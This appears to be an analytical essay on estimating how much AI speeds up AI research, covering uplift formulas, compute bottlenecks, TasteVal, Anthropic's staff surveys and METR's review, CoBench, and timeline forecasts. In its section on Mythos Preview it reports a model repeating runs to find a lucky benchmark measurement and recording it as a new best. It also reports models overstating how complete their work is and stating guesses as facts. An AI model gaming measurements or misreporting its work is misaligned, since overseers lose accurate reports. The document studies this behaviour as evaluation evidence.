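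In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt objects that Anthropic's statement could mean two very different things. If "uplift" means how much faster staff effectively work, Anthropic seems to be making decisions with a private model of AI progress that is much less concerning than the public ones. In that case, Greenblatt thinks Anthropic should publish the model, even informally, or let outsiders review it privately. Alternatively, the fourfold figure may mostly reflect staff impressions, and Anthropic may expect progress to double around the time the same survey gives a figure of 40. Greenblatt would accept that, but wants Anthropic to say so.

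Anthropic's later estimates are hard to reconcile with the April statement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of an August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of just under 2. For both documents to be right, uplift would have had to grow almost tenfold between spring and August, unless they measure different things.

### Whether labor can make up for missing compute

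A requirement as high as Anthropic's would make sense if compute were a hard bottleneck. Greenblatt's formula excludes that possibility by assumption. Its exponents stay the same however large uplift becomes, so enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. The constant-elasticity function allows for a bottleneck:

research speedup = [0.55 U^ρ + 0.45 C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

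Sigma is now the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. At σ = 1, the function is the same as Greenblatt's. With compute fixed (C = 1), it gives:

| σ | Research speedup at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double research | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 11 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

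At σ = 0.5, without more compute, research can go at most 2.2 times as fast and AI progress at most 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of 40 would fit a σ of about 0.56. At an uplift of 4, the effects of a hard and a soft bottleneck still differ only moderately, so a company could see clear gains from AI today and be wrong to expect them to continue.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate sigma from what AI companies buy. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace labor with compute, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and measured how strongly compute per employee rose as its relative price fell. They estimated a sigma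 of 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily.

A second version of the analysis assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, not just compute. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute. If a company's total compute and its largest training run both triple, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies have still shifted their spending toward compute. This suggests that they cannot replace the experiments with more research labor. The estimate of sigma was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

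The two versions therefore give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu's staff counts include people who do no research, and they filled in many missing wages from sources such as job postings. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was constant but different, such as the nine to one that You's estimate implies for OpenAI, the estimates of sigma would not change. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second version is especially sensitive to such changes, because assuming a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data.

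Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. But with another way of calculating compute prices, the first version gives a sigma of 0.89, just below the value at which bottlenecks begin to limit research. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Spending also gives a rough indication of the exponents. A company that wants as much research as possible for its money will buy more of each input until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. Cunningham and colleagues show that the exponent of labor then equals its share of research spending. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. With an exponent of one third, doubling research requires an uplift of 8, and doubling AI progress requires almost 16.

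That exponent is probably too low for this purpose. Cottier's figure covers the cost of developing particular models, including final training runs, not just research. It also reflects what companies pay for more staff, and making existing staff faster is worth more than hiring. A cost share describes only small changes around today's mix of inputs, so it doesn't show what would happen if labor became ten times as plentiful.

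Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better evidence by randomly assigning different amounts of labor and compute to their teams, perhaps using AI agents as the labor to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The argument for a soft bottleneck is that good researchers need less compute to learn the same thing. They can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and extrapolate, or stop a run once it is clearly failing. Greenblatt thinks the true function is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to one with strong complements. But small experiments can mislead when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, as in Davidson's example, so somebody eventually has to test it in a large run, though careful planning can reduce the number of such runs.

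METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic offers some company-wide evidence. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace of progress. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8, which implies an uplift of about 4.2 in Greenblatt's formula. When METR includes models from other companies, the estimated acceleration falls from 2 to 1.4 and the implied uplift falls to about 2. Either result would suggest that a fixed supply of compute has not stopped AI assistance from speeding up progress, though faster growth in the compute used for experiments might also have helped.

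The cause of the acceleration is disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, commenting on METR's result, points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that change. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be the same one-time gain from a new training method, a year later. In that case, it would be little evidence of how far AI labor can make up for missing compute.

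### A score measured in compute

Estimating research speed from most task scores requires several uncertain conversions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a test that avoids some of them by measuring how much compute an AI needs to get a research result.

TasteVal has eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but writes no experiment code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

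If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the AI needed 20, the AI gets a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best expert attempts. Its average run cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

This number can go directly into Greenblatt's formula, because using compute 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times as much of it. With uplift held at 1, research speedup would be 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, and AI progress speedup would be about 1.3. A percentage of tasks solved can't be used this way without guessing how many hours a solved task saves and what those hours are worth.

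However, the research speedup still depends on the exponent of compute. It would be 1.28 with an exponent of 0.3 and 1.79 with an exponent of 0.7. The staff's fourfold estimate may also already include the gain from choosing better experiments, since that is part of a researcher's output, and we would then be counting it twice. Kwa arrived at 2.83 by assuming that AI helps only with coding, so in principle that gain can be multiplied by the gain from better experiments. The result is 1.77 × 1.45, or about 2.6, which is enough to double AI progress. But this would require AI to choose all of the company's experiments and to outperform its researchers by the same margin as in TasteVal.

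There are good reasons to doubt that. TasteVal supplies the problems, so the score leaves out the choice of what to work on. Results are easy to check, usually within 10 minutes. Experiments run one at a time on a single chip, whereas a leading company runs many at once with vastly more computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the problems harder by withholding the scoring method and the data for checking progress, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. It may also overstate the human experts' advantage on the harder versions, because the experts had worked on the normal ones.

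The models also succeeded mainly by adapting and combining known methods. None of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the literature, though neither did the experts' submissions. Models were worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while one of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated a run.

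The unit also affects the trend. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored compute and compared only the final scores, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. This may be because scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so a slightly better method can match the expert's final score many hours earlier, even if it ends up only a little higher. Which trend matters more depends on whether a company mainly needs to reach known results with less compute or to find better ones.

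TasteVal provides some direct evidence that thinking can replace compute. The weakest model, GPT-4 from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, and the gap between it and the best model was equivalent to about 85 times as much compute, with the same coding agent and chip. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, and researchers don't need to run an experiment if they already know the result. All of this is evidence against a hard compute bottleneck in small experiments, but it doesn't settle whether researchers can do without the largest ones.

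### How long a speedup lasts

Greenblatt's formula gives the speed of research at the moment uplift rises, but it leaves out diminishing returns over time. As researchers use up the easier improvements, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains, so a company has to keep increasing its effort to maintain its pace.

Economists define the return to research, usually written r, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both labor and compute. For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. At that value, research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling.

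Suppose AI doubles research effort once, and effort then keeps tripling every year as before. If r is 1 and doubling effort initially doubles research speed, efficiency after t years is (2 × 3^t − 1) times its starting level, compared with 3^t without AI. In the first year, it grows fivefold instead of threefold. But the research speedup falls from 2 to 1.4 after six months, 1.2 after a year and 1.06 after two years. Eventually the company's algorithms are twice as efficient as they would have been, a lead of about seven and a half months.

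To keep research going twice as fast, effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If AI supplied the extra factor of 3 through labor alone, uplift would need to grow about 7.4-fold every year, using Greenblatt's exponent. In METR's survey of technical workers, value gains rose from 1.3 to 2 times in a year, though few of those workers were at leading AI companies.

Kwa points out that compute is growing too. It triples every year, which by itself multiplies research effort by about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be 5.1 times today's. Progress would not stay 5.1 times as fast, however, because at r = 1 effort has to grow ninefold in two years to keep the pace constant. Kwa's figure does not include additional staff, and without them even this increase in effort would be too small.

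The true r may be below 1 for research that relies on better software alone. Companies measured past efficiency gains while their training runs were growing, and larger runs make some algorithms look better. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much between an algorithm's discovery and its measurement.

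A speedup can last if better models keep raising uplift and that uplift helps produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop has to be to accelerate progress without more people or chips. They measure model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With r = 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. From the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself, although they see signs that it is getting stronger.

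This estimate covers the extra research labor that AI provides, but not the gains from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that since December 2025, TasteVal's compute multiplier has risen by about 15% for each point gained on the index. If leading companies saw the same gains, AI directed every experiment, and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider for the benefit of smarter AI researchers. If a third of the money still went to human researchers and more than about 30% went to experiments, the loop would not sustain itself under any of those values.

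## Replacing a researcher compared with speeding one up

Uplift means that people keep their jobs and get more done with AI, while substitution means that an AI does a person's or a team's whole job. AI can speed up research enormously without replacing anyone, and it can replace many people without speeding up research at all, so substitution is not simply a later stage of uplift.

### What counts as a replacement

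A claim that AI can replace researchers has to specify whose jobs it can do. In its staff surveys, Anthropic asks about replacing one entry-level researcher or engineer, which it calls L4. The threshold in its safety policy, as described in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, is a model that could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone lies in between, because it concerns a leading company's software engineers but not its scientists. An AI that could replace a new hire might still be useless for deciding what to research, which replacing the whole staff would require.

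A claim that AI can replace a researcher should also state what the AI costs. Anthropic's threshold requires competitive costs, "within a factor of five". This seems to mean that if a researcher costs $500,000 a year, an AI doing the same work for $2.5 million would still count. If that AI worked no faster than the researcher, the company would be paying more for the same progress. Replacing researchers speeds up research only when the AI workers are faster, better or more numerous than the people they replace, and running more of them uses chips that experiments also need.

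Finally, the claim has to state how much supervision the AI may receive. Junior researchers need supervision too, so a fair test would allow the AI about as much as they get. Supervision is already scarce at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The six-to-one ratio therefore doesn't mean that Claude was doing six people's jobs for each employee.

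### 95% of every job, or 95 jobs out of 100

An AI that instantly did 95% of every researcher's job but could never do the last 5% could not replace anyone, because every job would still need a person. But each researcher would finish the old workload in a twentieth of the time, so researcher uplift would be 20. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula then implies that research would go 5.2 times as fast and AI progress 3.8 times as fast. If checking the AI's work took another 5% of the old time, uplift would still be 10.

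Another AI might do 95 of the 100 jobs completely and give no help with the other five, which consist of choosing experiments. It would do the same share of the company's work as the first AI. The company would save 95 salaries, but its research would go no faster, because every project needs the five people who choose experiments, and they were already fully busy.

The other 95 people could retrain and help choose experiments. If each doubling of staff multiplies the value of their work by 1.5, as assumed for the hypothetical team of ten, 20 times as many people would create about 5.8 times the value.

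| What the AI can do | Whole jobs it can do | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of each of the 100 jobs | 0 | 20 |
| 95 whole jobs, and the company dismisses those 95 people | 95 | 1 |
| 95 whole jobs, and those 95 people retrain to choose experiments | 95 | 5.8 |

Job losses are a poor measure of substitution. If AI does 95% of every job at a company with 100 employees, the company could dismiss 95 of them and have the remaining five do the last 5% of everyone's work, even though the AI cannot do any whole job on its own. In practice, five people might struggle to keep track of 100 people's projects.

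In 2026, Anthropic's AI was closer to doing much of every job than to doing whole jobs. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code and was significantly speeding up its research. Yet in the September system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

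In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that AI was unlikely to speed up research dramatically unless it could replace researchers. A great deal of talent and compute already goes into improving models, so the company reasoned that a dramatic speedup would require AI that either could fill many senior research roles or had extreme specialized skills that staff would quickly notice.

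Greenblatt's formula supports part of this argument. Under the formula, doubling AI progress requires an uplift of about 5.3. By Amdahl's law, AI must speed up at least 81% of the work to provide that, so its help has to be broad. But it would not have to replace any researcher, because an AI that instantly did 85% of every job would give an uplift of 6.7.

### Why replacing junior staff may add little

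Suppose 20 of the company's 100 researchers are juniors, who together contribute a tenth of the value of its research. Replacing them with an AI that matches their speed, quality and cost adds nothing. The company gains only if it can run more copies of the AI than the number of juniors it would have hired.

In a Cobb-Douglas function where junior work has an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much junior labor multiplies the value of the company's research by 10^0.1, or 1.26. If each junior, human or AI, needs two hours of supervision a week from a senior colleague, 200 juniors take up 400 of the seniors' 3,200 weekly hours, up from 40 hours for the original 20. This reduces the gain from 26% to about 13%.

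The figures are invented. An AI that could do a junior's whole job would probably be useful for much else, because it would have to work on vague assignments for days, learn the team's priorities and check its own results. A senior researcher could hand much of their own week's work to an AI with those skills. Replacing a junior may therefore matter more as a sign of broad ability than for the value of the junior's work.

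Companies may also hire fewer juniors before any AI can replace one. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that its hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge and implementation. Both changes came as agents' working hours grew rapidly, but the timing does not prove that AI caused them. If it did, one likely reason is that experienced staff now give Claude small, well-defined tasks they would once have given to a new colleague.

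### Anthropic's case in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addressed the danger that AI could automate research and cause extremely rapid progress in AI or other powerful technologies. Anthropic argued that this danger arises when AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance a field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best. Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, could not replace even an entry-level AI researcher, so Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low.

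Anthropic previously relied on task tests to show that its models could not do a researcher's job. A model that fails one of these tests lacks something the job requires, but passing does not prove that it can do the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It reached or came close to the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the suite's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It still solved only about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified.

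Because most task tests were saturated, Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it more than 50% likely that better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months.

Staff said Opus 4.6 had "raw power" but could not manage an ambiguous task for a week. It also lacked the organizational knowledge needed to set priorities, had poor research taste, and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic thought the model might be approaching the level of entry-level staff on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, but was far from automating all of the company's research.

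### METR's review

METR reviewed this argument with access to non-public material, including the survey questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, May 2026).

METR's most serious objection to the survey concerned the answer options. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 45% would have produced the unanimous result Anthropic reported, and a 45% chance of having such a model within three months would not be a very low risk.

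The result was also not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 had chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk, the follow-up could lower the number of such answers but not raise it.

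One of the five never answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted this as a negative answer. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but also prepared an updated version of the review without the objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

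The survey's framing may also have influenced answers. The title referred to ASL-4, a higher safety level under Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input for ruling that level in or out. A label above the most important question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue, but thought it could lead people to understate what the model could do.

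METR considered the small sample another minor weakness. If the 15 clear answers had come from a random sample of technical staff, up to about 18% of all such staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because Anthropic had chosen people in different kinds of roles.

A larger sample would not make the answers more accurate if everyone made the same mistake. METR doubted that staff could answer accurately, citing its first developer trial, in which people misjudged AI's effect on their own work. It was especially skeptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate what it might do with better tools. The survey also specified "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out that word when it reported the results. This made the findings sound slightly stronger, because a model that fails with modest improvements might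 succeed with major ones.

METR also objected to the wider argument, because even a perfect survey about replacing staff would not have ruled out dramatic acceleration. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyzes the results, while people still do the essential job of choosing the overall direction of research. AI progress could then speed up massively, with all the dangers Anthropic had described. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly and ideally to compare how close AI was to automating each field.

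METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes, benchmark results and details of how staff used it, which made the risk look lower. Even with this information, METR thought it needed outside evidence to call the risk very low. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the original risk report alone.

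These outside checks also have limits. Months of public use can show that a model is harmless, but only after its release, and this evidence doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "<1% chance", or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long respondents had used the model. It suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which might give earlier warning. Anthropic had the right to block the review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

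### Mythos Preview and the judgment of staff

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not question them further this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

These five make up 28% of the respondents. For Opus 4.6, 31% had initially chosen one of the higher answers. The share did not rise, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model and the typical speedup staff reported had roughly doubled. With so few respondents, a real increase could easily have gone unnoticed. Respondents may also have had different jobs in mind, since some entry-level jobs are mostly well-defined coding while others require a lot of independent judgment.

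Anthropic gave the survey little weight. Its main evidence was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to check. The model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test, so its remaining weaknesses were in work that is hard to test.

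Anthropic described three sessions that illustrate those weaknesses. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting code optimizations to a different AI chip. The user found four factual errors over 38 turns. The tutorial's central idea was irrelevant because the model had not checked which method Anthropic's production models used. When the user asked for a "triple-check", four more bugs turned up, including a function that the model had invented. The model also mistook a training run's target for the amount completed and reported that the run had finished.

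In another session, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory answers, supporting the second with an outdated line of documentation recalled from memory. It sent a test request only when the user asked it to, and the test settled the question immediately.

In the remaining session, the model finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. In its notes, it described this as a search for a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it knew the typical time was about 7.58.

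Anthropic chose these examples to show the model's limits, so they can't be used to estimate how often it made such mistakes. The tutorial and the interface question show why the model needed close supervision, because the user discovered its errors only by continuing to ask. Anthropic did not expect better prompting to solve the problem in general, because several full-time employees had been working on such failures for months.

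By September, Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1's weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models. The model still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. It sometimes kept repeating actions that were not working or destroyed its own work.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic before its release and found a similar pattern. The model was markedly better than Anthropic's public models at a constrained version of the contest to train a small language model quickly, where progress is easy to measure. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively concluded that the model was not capable enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it.

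### CoBench

Anthropic built CoBench to test its models on real research problems from inside the company. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified, which does not appear in the snapshot. Unlike an ordinary coding test, CoBench requires the model to search through a large amount of the context that an experienced employee would have.

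The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives these scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Model 2 (for internal use only) | 62.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |

Anthropic believes that a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much higher. The September system card repeats this figure as evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short, but does not derive it.

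Anthropic's engineers solved every problem in the test, so the staff as a whole would score 100%. This is one argument for a high requirement, which could be set somewhat below 100% to allow for grader mistakes or snapshots that lack a crucial clue. But the engineers who solved a problem may have had more time than the model, and they could run new experiments or ask colleagues. It would be better to base the requirement on how engineers who had not worked on the problems perform on the same snapshots. If they solved 60%, Model 2 would already match a typical engineer at this kind of diagnosis. If they solved 95%, the 85% requirement would be too low.

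The scores also understate how many of Anthropic's problems the models can diagnose. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. If these were half of the original set and Model 2 also solved all of them, its score on the full set would be about 81% instead of 62.8%, and the 85% requirement would correspond to 92.5%. Removing these problems especially lowers Mythos Preview's score, yet it still did better than the later Mythos 5.

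Small differences in score may not show which model is more useful. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it investigated problems less thoroughly.

A low score on CoBench is also better evidence against full substitution than a high score would be for it, because CoBench covers only problems that somebody had already noticed, considered worth solving and solved. Researchers have to notice problems themselves, decide which ones matter and work on questions that may have no answer. A low score is weak evidence about acceleration, because diagnosing even half of these problems could save engineers a lot of time.

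Opus 4.6 has already passed a threshold of this kind, the entry-level mark on Anthropic's older internal suite. Anthropic concluded from its staff's judgment that the model still could not do the job. That conclusion was probably correct, so a CoBench score of 85% might not settle the question either.

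## Forecasts that turn scores and speedups into dates

To turn today's score or speedup into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast it will grow and what level counts as the goal. The AI Futures Project publishes such forecasts, along with their formulas and the values each member chose for them. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027. Since then it has mostly forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

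### From a time horizon to a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) starts from METR's time horizon. The simplest version needs the current horizon, its doubling time, and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would have.

To see how the guess affects the date, suppose AI now has a horizon of 4 hours that doubles every five months. Both numbers are invented. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 500 times as long and would take about nine doublings to reach. The last column assumes instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

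| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Doublings | Wait with constant doublings | Wait with ever faster doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 5.4 | 27 months | 22 months |
| One year of work | 9.0 | 45 months | 31 months |
| Three years of work | 10.6 | 53 months | 34 months |
| No finite length is enough | unlimited | forever | 50 months |

The forecasters argued that doublings should get faster because AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which a constant doubling time never allows. They also argued that the trend might slow, because chip production, investment and hiring cannot keep growing at their recent rates forever, although AI that speeds up research would push the trend upward again. Their full model therefore replaces calendar time with effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency,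 and runs many simulations with different values.

By mid-2026, the group thought the method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon did, and people strongly disagreed about how the trend would bend. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already cut the required horizon from three years of work to one, at 80% reliability. With a constant doubling time of five months, that change alone brings the date forward by eight months. Both horizons are far beyond the data, since METR's longest tasks at the time took about 30 hours.

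The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. These two horizons are about six doublings apart, or two and a half years at five months per doubling. An Automated Coder has to do all of a company's coding, so the shorter horizon seems more relevant, but METR's trend doesn't measure it.

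### Extrapolating coding uplift

In mid-2026, the group added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

where U is coding uplift now, A is coding uplift when the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles.

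Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That would put full automation in the spring of 2028.

The estimate of 2 is a judgment based on conflicting evidence. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the lower result from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. He also considered the 4 reported by Anthropic's staff and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all research labor. The table shows the wait for several starting values, including Greenblatt's published guess of 1.55, each ending at an uplift of 20.

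| Coding uplift now | Doublings needed | Wait if D = 3.5 months | Wait if D = 5 months | Wait if D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 31 months | 44 months | 71 months |
| 1.55 | 5.1 | 18 months | 26 months | 41 months |
| 2 | 4.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

With a five-month doubling time, using 1.55 instead of 4 changes the date by about a year. That is a modest difference given how far apart the two estimates of the present are, but it is half the wait that Greenblatt's figure implies.

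The comparison also mixes coding uplift with uplift across all of a researcher's work, which is what Greenblatt's 1.55 described. If coding made up half the job before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula would convert a researcher uplift of 1.55 into a coding uplift of 2.4, and the wait for the Automated Coder would fall from 26 months to 19. A researcher uplift of 4 would become a coding uplift of 16, and the wait would be less than two months. AI was clearly not that close to replacing Anthropic's engineers in the spring of 2026, so either the staff's figure of 4 was too high or it measured something else.

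An advantage of this method is that the forecast is not very sensitive to the end point. The group's full model gives a median uplift of 32 at full automation, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the true value to be somewhat lower. Using 32 instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. An error in the doubling time, D, matters more, because each extra month in D adds more than four months to the wait.

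The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys. According to the group, these showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the figure of 4, was more capable than the long-term trend predicted. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, who both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

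Anthropic's published average for August 2025 was a gain of 50%, not 25%. Starting from 1.5, the same rise to 4 gives a doubling time of 2.7 months before any correction. The doubling time is very sensitive to small differences in early survey answers because it is calculated after subtracting 1, and the result is small when the starting number is close to 1.

The forecasters argue that a constant bias in the staff's answers would not affect the doubling time much. That is true if people exaggerate the gain, always reporting a 20% gain as 40%, but not if they overstate their speed by a constant factor. Dividing the reported speedups of 1.5 and 4 by 1.2 leaves 1.25 and 3.3, which shortens the doubling time to 2.2 months. Dividing them by 1.5, the overestimate in METR's first trial, leaves 1 and 2.7. AI would then have given no help in August 2025, and the doubling time could not be calculated.

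Extending Kokotajlo's curve backward gives an uplift of about 1.25 in the autumn of 2025. That is compatible with METR's second trial, whose estimates of 1.04 and 1.22 were probably too low. The curve gives about 1.1 for early 2025, but developers in METR's first trial worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. A curve of this form cannot go below 1, so it cannot describe a period when AI slowed people down.

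In the full model, growth isn't exactly exponential. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and uplift minus 1 doubles faster as that share approaches 100%. The group also fixed an error that had made the dates in an earlier version too early. That version assumed that people alone had produced all progress so far. Since AI was already helping, the model's estimate of capability growth per unit of human effort was too high, and the speedup from AI was then added on top.

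### Revenue, and whether the methods confirm each other

For its remaining method, the group fits a curve relating the leading AI company's yearly revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guesses what revenue such a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. The forecasters tried to allow for this by assuming that revenue growth would slow. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and they estimated current growth at five- to sevenfold.

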